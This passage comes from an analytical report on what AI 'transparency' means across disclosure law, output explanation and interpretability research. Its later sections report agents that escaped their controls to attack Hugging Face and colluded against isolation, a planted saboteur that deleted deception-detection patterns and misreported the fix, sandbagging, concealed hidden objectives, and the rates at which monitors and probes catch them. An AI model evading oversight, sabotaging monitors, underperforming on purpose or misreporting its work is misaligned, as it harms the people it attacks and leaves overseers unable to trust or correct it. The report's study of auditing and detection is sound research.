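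Amodei does connect the two senses. He argues that if companies had to publish their practices, they could learn from one another and the public could see which behaved more responsibly, which would encourage a "race to the top". He also says that such legislation, along with more research and export controls on chips, might determine whether researchers solve interpretability before AI becomes extremely powerful. The argument is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that public comparison can get companies to disclose more, but that is different from getting them to do more research.

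The essay also contains two timescales that are easy to confuse. Anthropic's goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei's own prediction is more cautious. On the trajectory of early 2025, he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Both the goal and the prediction concern detecting problems, which is a smaller achievement than fully explaining what a model computes.

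### "Transparency" in Anthropic's policy proposals

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) uses "transparency" only to mean disclosure. The proposal would cover the largest developers, for example those with annual revenue of around $100 million or research or capital spending of around $1 billion. Each would publish a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks, certify that it was following the plan, and release a system card with every new model. A company that lied about its compliance would break the law, so existing whistleblower protections would apply.

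This is unambiguous, and Anthropic fairly describes the aim as "public visibility into safety practices". But the announcement does not mention interpretability, even though Amodei had suggested in April that companies disclose how they use it.

The omission matters for one risk the plans would have to cover, which is harm from models that act on their own in ways their developers didn't intend. In April, Amodei had argued that developers struggle to rule out such behaviour because they can't see inside their models. Under the July proposal, a developer would publish its method for assessing a risk that, on Amodei's account, nobody can yet assess well. Publication would still be useful because outsiders could criticise a poor method, but a published plan wouldn't show that the developer can detect the problem.

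By June 2026, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that by transparency he had meant developers disclosing their safety procedures and tests, and reporting critical safety incidents. He says this was the right approach while the risks were still unclear, because it would produce evidence for better-targeted laws. Because he thinks the risks have now arrived, he says it is "time to go beyond transparency". He wants regulation modelled on aviation, with compulsory third-party testing for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

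The phrase "beyond transparency" could mislead someone who remembers the essay from 2025. California's disclosure law had been in force for about five months, and Amodei had concluded that laws of this kind were too weak, not that researchers had seen inside the models and found that this didn't help. Anyone who quoted the June essay as evidence against interpretability research would be misreading it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* avoids the problem by adding one word, and reports that he thinks existing transparency *legislation* is not enough.

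The "Transparency" section of Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* covers slightly more than disclosure. It would require developers to publish safety frameworks, system cards and regular risk reports, but also to test their models and regularly engage independent evaluators. Separate headings for the duties to publish and to test would be clearer, but the single heading is unlikely to mislead anyone.

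### Two glosses on disclosure

People who summarise proposals like these sometimes overstate what the proposals would reveal. In July 2025, Axios reported on Anthropic's plan and described "transparency" as a policy that gives people "an idea of how the AI systems around them are working". Under the plan, people would have learned how developers assess and reduce risks, but very little about how the systems work.

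This looks to me like loose wording more than a serious error. "How they are working" can also mean how well they are performing, and a system card does report some of that. Axios concluded that transparency is a light-touch approach to policy, which is true of disclosure. But a reader might expect to learn more about AI systems than the plan would provide.

A January 2026 legal commentary, which Mondaq republished, says that the "black box" nature of AI makes risk assessment difficult and that California's SB 53 "addresses this" by imposing transparency and reporting rules. If "black box" means a network that nobody understands, addressing the problem requires mechanistic insight, but the law supplies documents. The commentary doesn't explain how the documents would help anyone understand the network.

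Even on a more generous reading of the sentence, "addresses this" is an overstatement. A company lawyer may consider an AI product a black box because the vendor won't say how it tested the product. SB 53 reduces that kind of secrecy for some models and some risks, but it concentrates on catastrophes, so it may not help a lawyer who wants to know whether a product discriminates in hiring.

The rest of the commentary is a practical checklist, and most of it would be just as useful without the opening. One item advises lawyers to decide what "discover" means, because SB 53 doesn't define the word and the deadline for reporting an incident depends on it. If a model deceives its developer, discovery may depend on seeing inside the black box. The law doesn't help with that, and the opening obscures this limit.

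Legislators have made a similar shift. In Recital 72 of the EU's AI Act, for example, they start with the opacity of AI systems and then call for instructions for use.

Imprecision is more forgivable in headlines. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) is about audits that measure the outputs and effects of AI systems without examining their internal workings. The article explains this almost immediately, so anyone who reads past the title will know what the auditors do.

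### From reliability to interpretability

Some writers shift towards mechanistic insight instead of away from it. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* asks the federal government to fund interpretability research. It quotes the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, leaders won't adopt them and Congress won't fund them.

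The quotation is about reliability. A system can be reliable without anyone knowing why it works, so the commission's warning doesn't by itself show that the government should pay for interpretability. The memo supplies some of the missing argument. Its author suggests that interpretability could help developers correct outdated facts in a model and remove secrets it has memorised, with less damage to its performance, and block jailbreaks by showing what dangerous knowledge the model has. These benefits are relevant, but they are mostly hopes for future research. The commission's separate recommendation to increase funding for interpretability supports the memo better than the warning does.

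The memo changes Amodei's prediction. He bet that interpretability would be able to diagnose problems reliably within 5 to 10 years. The memo says "AI companies project" that it could take 5 to 10 years to reliably understand models' internals. This presents one executive's bet as a projection by several companies, and it replaces diagnosing problems with understanding internals. The memo uses the figure to argue that the research is too slow, so readers who want to rely on that argument should check what Amodei wrote.

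Its recommendation on government purchasing is where a shift in meaning could do the most practical harm. The author wants federal agencies to prefer "interpretable" AI for high-stakes uses, meaning systems whose inner workings people understand better. But a purchasing officer who used NIST's definition, which is about what an output means, could give the preference to a model with a clear user guide. Vendors would have good reason to encourage this, because writing a guide is much easier than explaining a large network. The author admits that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult, and the recommendation probably shouldn't take effect until someone has solved that problem.

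### Nelson's "algorithmic agnotology"

Alondra Nelson thinks companies benefit from a shift in the opposite direction, in which they present things they know, or could find out, as things that nobody can know. Nelson is a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study who led the White House science office for part of the Biden administration.

Alondra Nelson describes some practices of AI companies as "algorithmic agnotology"; "agnotology" is the historian Robert Proctor's term for the deliberate production of ignorance. According to Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab’s Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI’s agnotology* (2025), Nelson compared AI companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which sowed doubt about the harm they caused. The abstract in Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025) lists "selective transparency"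 among the companies' methods, along with describing AI's limitations as mysterious when they are systemic.

In her abstract for a lecture a year later, Harvard's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), she makes the argument more precise by distinguishing epistemic uncertainty, which more research could resolve, from stochastic uncertainty, which is inherent. She argues that companies blur the two and so present "strategic opacity as technical inevitability".

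Three questions about the refused loan show what she means, and also where her distinction needs an addition.

| Question | Who knows the answer? | What would help? |
|---|---|---|
| Did an earlier version of the model fail the name-swapping test? | The developer | Disclosure |
| What computation led to the refusal? | Nobody yet | Research on the model's internals |
| If the model picks its words partly at random, will it refuse the same application next time? | Nobody can be sure in advance | Many repeated runs, to measure how often it refuses |

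Suppose the developer answers all three questions by saying that AI is a black box. That answer would be fair for the computation and tolerable for the next run, and Nelson's two kinds of uncertainty cover both. It would be false for the failed test, because the developer has the result on file. The developer knows that result and is keeping it secret, and a law could require its disclosure.

### How much do companies disguise?

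There is good evidence that companies withhold what they know. *When the black box problem becomes the default message*, a post about a conference talk Nelson gave in 2026, lists unpublished research, findings from staff who try to break the models, and internal monitoring logs as examples. It adds that system cards often appear on the day of release, so outsiders can't comment beforehand. Anthropic told the Foundation Model Transparency Index that the information for 27 of the index's 100 indicators was proprietary.

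A company that calls information "proprietary" is openly refusing to disclose it. Nelson makes a stronger claim, that companies blame the technology for gaps they created themselves. Google's statement that its training datasets "may" include copyrighted material comes fairly close to this, because Google could presumably check many of its sources. But the copyright status of billions of web pages is hard to establish, and a lawyer's cautious "may" is weak evidence of an industry-wide strategy.

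Some people in the industry also say that effort could reduce our ignorance of how AI works. Amodei calls for research because he thinks it can succeed. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes a *Science* editorial in which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Robert West warn about what may happen "without sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible". A company that wanted people to accept inscrutability as inevitable would not choose those words, but the words could still serve the company's interests if readers concluded that they must wait for the research before asking about anything else.

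### The ignorance that is real

Nelson (2026) accepts in *Field Theory* that some ignorance is real. She blames opacity on "commercial decisions to deploy systems that are not fully understood". This is the most persuasive version of her argument, because it holds companies responsible without accusing them of pretending. A developer is responsible for choosing to sell a model even if it does not know why the model refuses a loan.

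She then goes further and says that systems are hard to interrogate because opacity is profitable, not because complexity makes transparency impossible. This seems right for training data and test results, but it is at best a partial explanation for a network's internals. Google released Gemma's weights, so commercial secrecy can't explain why Tripathy and Buckmann failed to find a pattern for race inside the model. As central bank researchers, they also have no obvious reason to make Google's model seem mysterious.

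Critics of the industry also say that people don't understand these models, so the claim does not depend on the word of companies that might profit from it. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe, the algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil writes that "even the coders don't really 'understand' algorithms". Hendrycks and Hiscott, who think Anthropic's research programme is misguided, argue that large networks may be too complex for anyone to explain in full.

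Critics of the "black box" label can overcorrect. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* objects to news reports about a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer. Axios had reminded its readers that the inner workings of such models are a black box. The critic reasonably points out that Anthropic wrote the scenario, including the engineer's affair, so the threat was less mysterious than the coverage implied. But the critic also says that "we know how LLMs work", because they associate words in a vast mathematical space. That describes the general design, and it would be equally true of a model that never blackmailed anyone. The same passage concedes that people can't see how a model derives particular associations from its training data, which is a large part of what interpretability researchers want to find out.

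### What people can ask for anyway

The cultural scientist Maya Indira Ganesh says the black-box image leads people to demand transparency or explainability from algorithms "rather than of the institutions that create and maintain them". For example, an applicant may ask only what happened inside the model, and not why the bank bought it. HOLO quotes Ganesh's passage in *Maya Indira Ganesh considers the performative force of AI imaginaries*.

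O'Neil reaches a similar conclusion from the auditor's side. She considers understanding a misleading and unattainable goal, and checks how a system treated real people by using all the historical data she can get. That requires somebody to hand over the data. Nelson, who co-wrote a book called *Auditing AI*, describes the same dependence in Reimagining the Internet's *Alondra Nelson*. She hopes the book will show people that they can question AI systems without knowing the difference between "model weights and parameters". (The two terms mean nearly the same thing, which rather supports her.)

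Nelson also uses mortgages as an example but reaches a different conclusion from Amodei. At the White House she led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles published in 2022. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), she explains two of the Blueprint's basic ideas: people should know when AI plays a part in a decision as important as a mortgage, and should have some recourse if they disagree with the result. A bank can tell an applicant that it used a model, and give her someone to appeal to, without anyone having seen inside the model. The person who hears the appeal would still need her file, the reasons for the refusal, and the authority to overrule the model.

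## Which risks each sense can expose

Evidence that exposes one risk may be useless for exposing another. For example, an applicant who wins her appeal has dealt with the risk of a wrong decision about her, but she still doesn't know whether the model turns other people down because of their religion or whether the developer skipped a safety test.

The table gives rough judgements on six risks. Behavioural testing has its own column because it can expose several of these risks without using anything from the other three columns.

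| Risk | Disclosure | Explanation of outputs | Mechanistic insight | Behavioural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed incidents or skipped tests | Yes, if the developer knows and someone can make it tell | Helps establish why an incident happened | No | Outsiders can repeat a skipped test, or notice an incident's effects |
| Unlawful data use | Yes, if it is specific enough | No | Hints about recent training | Hints, if the model reproduces training material |
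| Discriminatory decisions | Yes, if the developer or user publishes results by group | Sometimes, but it may omit the real reason | Sometimes, depending on the bias | Yes, if testers compare the right groups |
| A wrong individual decision | Yes, if the person can see her file | Yes, if it lists the facts used | Rarely needed | Can confirm that an error mattered |
| Dangerous capability | Only what tests have found | Written reasoning may show a model holding back | Unproven | Yes, unless the model underperforms on purpose |
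| A hidden objective | Training data helps auditors a great deal | Weak, since the model may deny it | Sometimes | Often, but less so if the model has learned to conceal it |

Some of these judgements rest on real incidents, and others on experiments with models that researchers trained to misbehave. Those experiments are better evidence of what a method can find than of how often ordinary models have the problem.

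### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused families over childcare benefits, with the help of an algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Thousands of children from these families ended up in foster care. According to Busuioc and colleagues, officials told people who challenged the system that they couldn't access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified decisions by saying "because the algorithm said so".

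The two replies point to different problems. The inputs were data fed into the system, so in principle an official could have printed them and handed them over. Perhaps the officials lacked permission to see them, or the system kept no usable record. Either way, the families needed disclosure, because a family that saw its own file could have pointed out a wrong entry.

An official who says "because the algorithm said so" doesn't know the reason for the decision. A list of the factors behind the flag would have helped both the official and the family. But it isn't clear from Busuioc and colleagues' account whether the reason was beyond everyone's understanding or whether a specialist could have explained the algorithm to the official.

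Someone with a list of flagged families and a record of their backgrounds could have discovered the discrimination by comparing the rates, without understanding the algorithm. The comparison would have worked equally well for a checklist or a neural network. The affair is therefore a strong argument for disclosure and testing but a weak one for research into models' internals, although it is easy to cite as a warning about black boxes.

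If nobody acts on what an authority discloses, Busuioc and colleagues regard that as a failure of accountability and not of transparency.

Comparing rates works only if someone thinks to compare the right groups. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in clinical models and had an AI auditor try to identify each one. (A *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they know what an audit should find.) For racial bias, all three tools they tried for examining the models' internals helped the auditor. For age bias, steering, which alters the model's activations, made the auditor less successful.

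Without such tools, the auditor did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their own text. An auditor that relies on conversation may therefore miss biased models that don't mention the bias. Testing with matched patients who differ only in age would reveal the bias even in those models, but the auditor would first have to suspect age.

Examining a model's internals is even less useful for a single wrong decision, such as a refusal based on a stranger's missed payment, because the model would be working normally from false information.

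### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Agents are models that can take actions, such as running programs, without a person approving each one.) OpenAI said the agents had bypassed its internal controls and reached the open internet, the broadcaster CNA reports.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The public therefore heard about the attack from the victim before the developer knew its own models were responsible. A duty to disclose would have made little difference that week, because OpenAI couldn't report what it hadn't found, but better monitoring might have helped.

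On 26 August, METR published further details in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked. This is an explanation of outputs, and a model's written reasoning may be incomplete. The account was still useful, and producing it didn't require tracing circuits.

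Other incidents took longer to reach the public. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covers breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, which happened during misconfigured tests going back to April. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). CNA mentions further incidents that outside researchers identified and linked to OpenAI's agents.

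The dates alone don't show how much of each delay came from companies not noticing a problem and how much from not reporting it. Only disclosure can fix the reporting delay, and in the United States it is still largely voluntary. CNA notes that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public unless there is a data breach, harm to investors or consumers, or a rule specific to its industry. A bill in Congress would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight.

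### An audit for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. A red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the automated system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model. Between them, they used behavioural tests, tools for examining the model's internals, and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

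The result is encouraging, but the teams could combine several methods, so it isn't clear evidence for any one of them. It also suggests that disclosure matters for a risk that seems to be a matter for mechanistic research. A developer's own staff can search the training data, but outside auditors usually can't, so unless someone gave them the data, they would be in much the same position as the team that failed.

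People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that could repeat it many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and for searching the training data were both key to finding the objective. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

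### Later audits

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether such results hold for more than one model. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and taught them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model, usually with one additional tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

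With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which didn't use the target model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It had another AI model write many fragments of text, which the target model continued outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools for examining or altering internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the investigator slightly worse on those with the strongest training in concealment. Steering models towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads.

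Examining the models' internals sometimes helped a great deal. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when discussing particular laws. In one version, chat alone exposed this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts and a sparse autoencoder raised the number to 8, but the text-continuation tool exposed it in 15.

Internals may contain more useful evidence than these results suggest. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed it up. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training, so success rates could be lower for real models.

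Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit in a similar way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. In one test, a user asked a saboteur to fix a monitoring program that kept crashing. The saboteur deleted the patterns the program used to detect deception, then reported that it had "simplified the risk detector". Anyone who read that explanation but not the edit would have thought the problem was solved.

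A human auditor using an automated auditor's results sorted all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but lost them when summarising thousands of transcripts. None of the saboteurs had been trained to evade audits, so auditors might do worse against models that had.

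A model can hide dangerous capabilities by failing a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team built models and a blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers. To win, the blue team had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, assign every honest model no more than 50%, and give evidence that a referee found clear enough. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough.

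A capability test is much better evidence when the model passes than when it fails, because a model that fails to complete a dangerous task may be unable to do it or may be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to.

The audits also show that training data can leave traces in a model. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the investigator's tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it generated users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the bias. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work in which an AI agent inferred what a model's additional training was about more accurately by comparing the model's activations before and after that training than by questioning the model.

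Neither method would show that a developer used data unlawfully. If a model can recite a chapter of a novel, the chapter was probably in its training data, but the developer may have had a licence. If the model can't, the novelist has learned almost nothing. She still needs the developer to disclose whether it used her book and where it got the text.

### What people expect from published documents

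What people expect from these methods is harder to establish than what the methods can do. People may expect published documents to reveal how a model works internally. The survey by Smith and colleagues is the most direct evidence, and it suggests that most ordinary users don't think about such documents at all. Only 29% of ordinary users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73% of people who build AI products and 68% of people who work on AI policy.

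Smith and colleagues asked three groups what matters most in an AI tool, and accuracy and privacy were the top two concerns in each. Builders were more likely than ordinary users to care about understanding how the tool works. When ordinary users imagined asking a chatbot about their health, 74% put sources among the three most useful features, 66% chose an explanation, and only 4% chose an independent audit.

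The survey covers what people want and what they believe is available, but not what they think a system card would reveal. It also can't show how many people want mechanistic insight, because none of the 13 features on its list would reveal what a network computes. That omission is a little odd, since Smith and colleagues introduce transparency as "making the inner workings of AI systems understandable".

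Smith and colleagues argue that the word "transparency" creates false impressions. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, mainly requires companies to make clear when content comes from AI. The researchers think calling such laws "transparency legislation" could lead people to believe the wider problem has been dealt with, and would prefer "disclosure". They may well be right, but this is only an argument, because they didn't ask anyone what the name of a law led them to expect.

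The claim that mixing the senses has raised people's expectations is supported only by argument, since nobody seems to have tested it experimentally. Researchers could test it by describing the same law to two groups, calling it a "transparency law" for one and a "disclosure law" for the other, and asking both what they expect to find out.

The evidence that people trust explanations too much is somewhat better. Smith and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which data scientists over-trusted and misused the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP. Rozario and Čevora noticed in their consultancy work that users sometimes preferred a simplified, much less accurate explanation to the model itself, or wrongly took the explanation to show cause and effect. They also complain that people outside the field use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" almost interchangeably. But their observations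 are anecdotes, and people might trust a simple chart too much whatever it is called.

The evidence about policymakers comes mostly from what they have written. Staff of the California Assembly expected a lot from disclosure when they described transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability, but they didn't claim that it would show how a network reaches its answers.

### Whether insight would satisfy a duty to explain

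Amodei's mortgage example is the clearest case of someone expecting insight into a model's internals to meet a legal duty. One executive's essay doesn't show that this expectation is common, and Smith and colleagues didn't ask about it.

The expectation is mostly mistaken. An American bank with a complete and correct graph of the computation would still have to write its letter, and under *Dun & Bradstreet* a European company couldn't simply send the graph.

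Amodei says companies also keep opaque models out of finance and safety-critical work because developers can't fully set limits on what the models do, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. This problem would remain even if no law required an explanation, and insight into the models' internals might help more with it.

### Nanda's case against relying on internals

Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The reasoning is that a sophisticated model could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes, so researchers should look there for deception. The goal therefore doesn't depend on a confusion between words.

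Neel Nanda used to accept even the strong form of this claim, that research on internals is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) explains why he changed his mind. The post was partly a response to Amodei's essay, but Nanda later corrected it because Amodei hadn't explicitly made the strong claim. Nanda, who is well placed to know, says the belief is common among people who work on AI safety, though this is testimony rather than a measurement.

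Nanda thinks the usual argument for studying models' internals applies a double standard. Its supporters recognise that models can fool behavioural tests, but assume that research on internals has no equally serious flaws. Superposition and errors in researchers' tools prevent confident conclusions even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. It is also very hard to prove that a model isn't deceptive, because researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%.

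A commenter suggested a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where the deception might be. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers have tried to explain.

Nanda doesn't trust behavioural methods to be highly reliable either, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that any current approach will achieve that for a system far more intelligent than people. He still considers interpretability worth investing in as one of several imperfect safeguards. Others include having a second model read a model's written reasoning, questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies, and setting up situations that tempt a model to misbehave.

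Combining a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning with a check on the model's internals helps more if the two methods fail in different ways. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of deceptive acts and the check misses 30%. If their failures are independent, only 6% of the acts get past both. But if both miss the same skilful deceptions, adding the second method may achieve very little.

One commenter objected that behavioural methods may look better in research than they would in practice. Companies work much harder to make a commercial model sound friendly than researchers do with a test model, so a commercial model's internals could be more trustworthy than its text. OpenAI's findings about Astra's written reasoning make this objection stronger than it was in 2025.

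By December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for a near-complete understanding of models. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) praised Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers made the model less likely to think it was in a test. They did this without elaborate methods, by subtracting the difference between the model's activations when a prompt described a test and when a prompt described a real user.

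He also reported that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods beat them at detecting a concept researchers could already name. He saw another use in investigating incidents. If a model puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code, for example, a careful study of the model might show whether it was confused.

### Lie detectors in late 2026

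One of the simpler methods is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise something in a model's activations. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". Strictly speaking, a probe doesn't provide mechanistic insight, because it can detect that a model is lying without showing how the model produced the lie.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. To check an agent, they pause it after each action and add a question, such as whether it did anything the user hadn't asked for. They fill in the answer "No", then separately "Yes", and compare the probe's scores. If "No" scores much more like a lie than "Yes", the action is suspicious.

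Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes and text monitors on agents that had an ordinary task and sometimes also secret instructions to do something else. Given one step towards the secret task and one innocent step, the best probe ranked the secret one as more suspicious 98.7% of the time. The best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions did so 97.7% of the time. The difference is small, but the probes cost far less to run. Monitors that also read the agent's reasoning might have done better, but the researchers left them out because they expect future models' reasoning to become less informative.

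In another of their experiments, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so no one could have told from the text which model was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in this setting.

Even with a 3% false alarm rate, most flags will be wrong if lies are rare. Suppose a company checks 100,000 denials, of which 100 are lies. The probe would catch 94 of them, but it would also flag about 3,000 honest denials, so only about one flagged denial in 33 would be a lie. The flags are good enough for deciding what to investigate further, but not for concluding that a particular model is deceptive.

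Lie detectors are also difficult to evaluate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by ignoring intent and looking only for statements that the model believes are false. They infer this belief when the conversation already contains the truth, when the model gives the true answer if it has no incentive to lie, or when its training instilled the belief.

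The third way is open to doubt. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that some test models may not believe the things they supposedly lie about, and reports failures of introspection in Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues can partly answer this doubt, because their models readily confessed until further training taught them not to. That suggests the models did know about their hidden behaviours.

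A detector of false statements will also miss deception that involves none. When Claude Sonnet 4 rejected an application after a change in the applicant's religion, it accurately cited her debt-to-income ratio. A probe could have flagged a false statement only if someone had asked whether religion made a difference and the model had denied it while knowing that it did.
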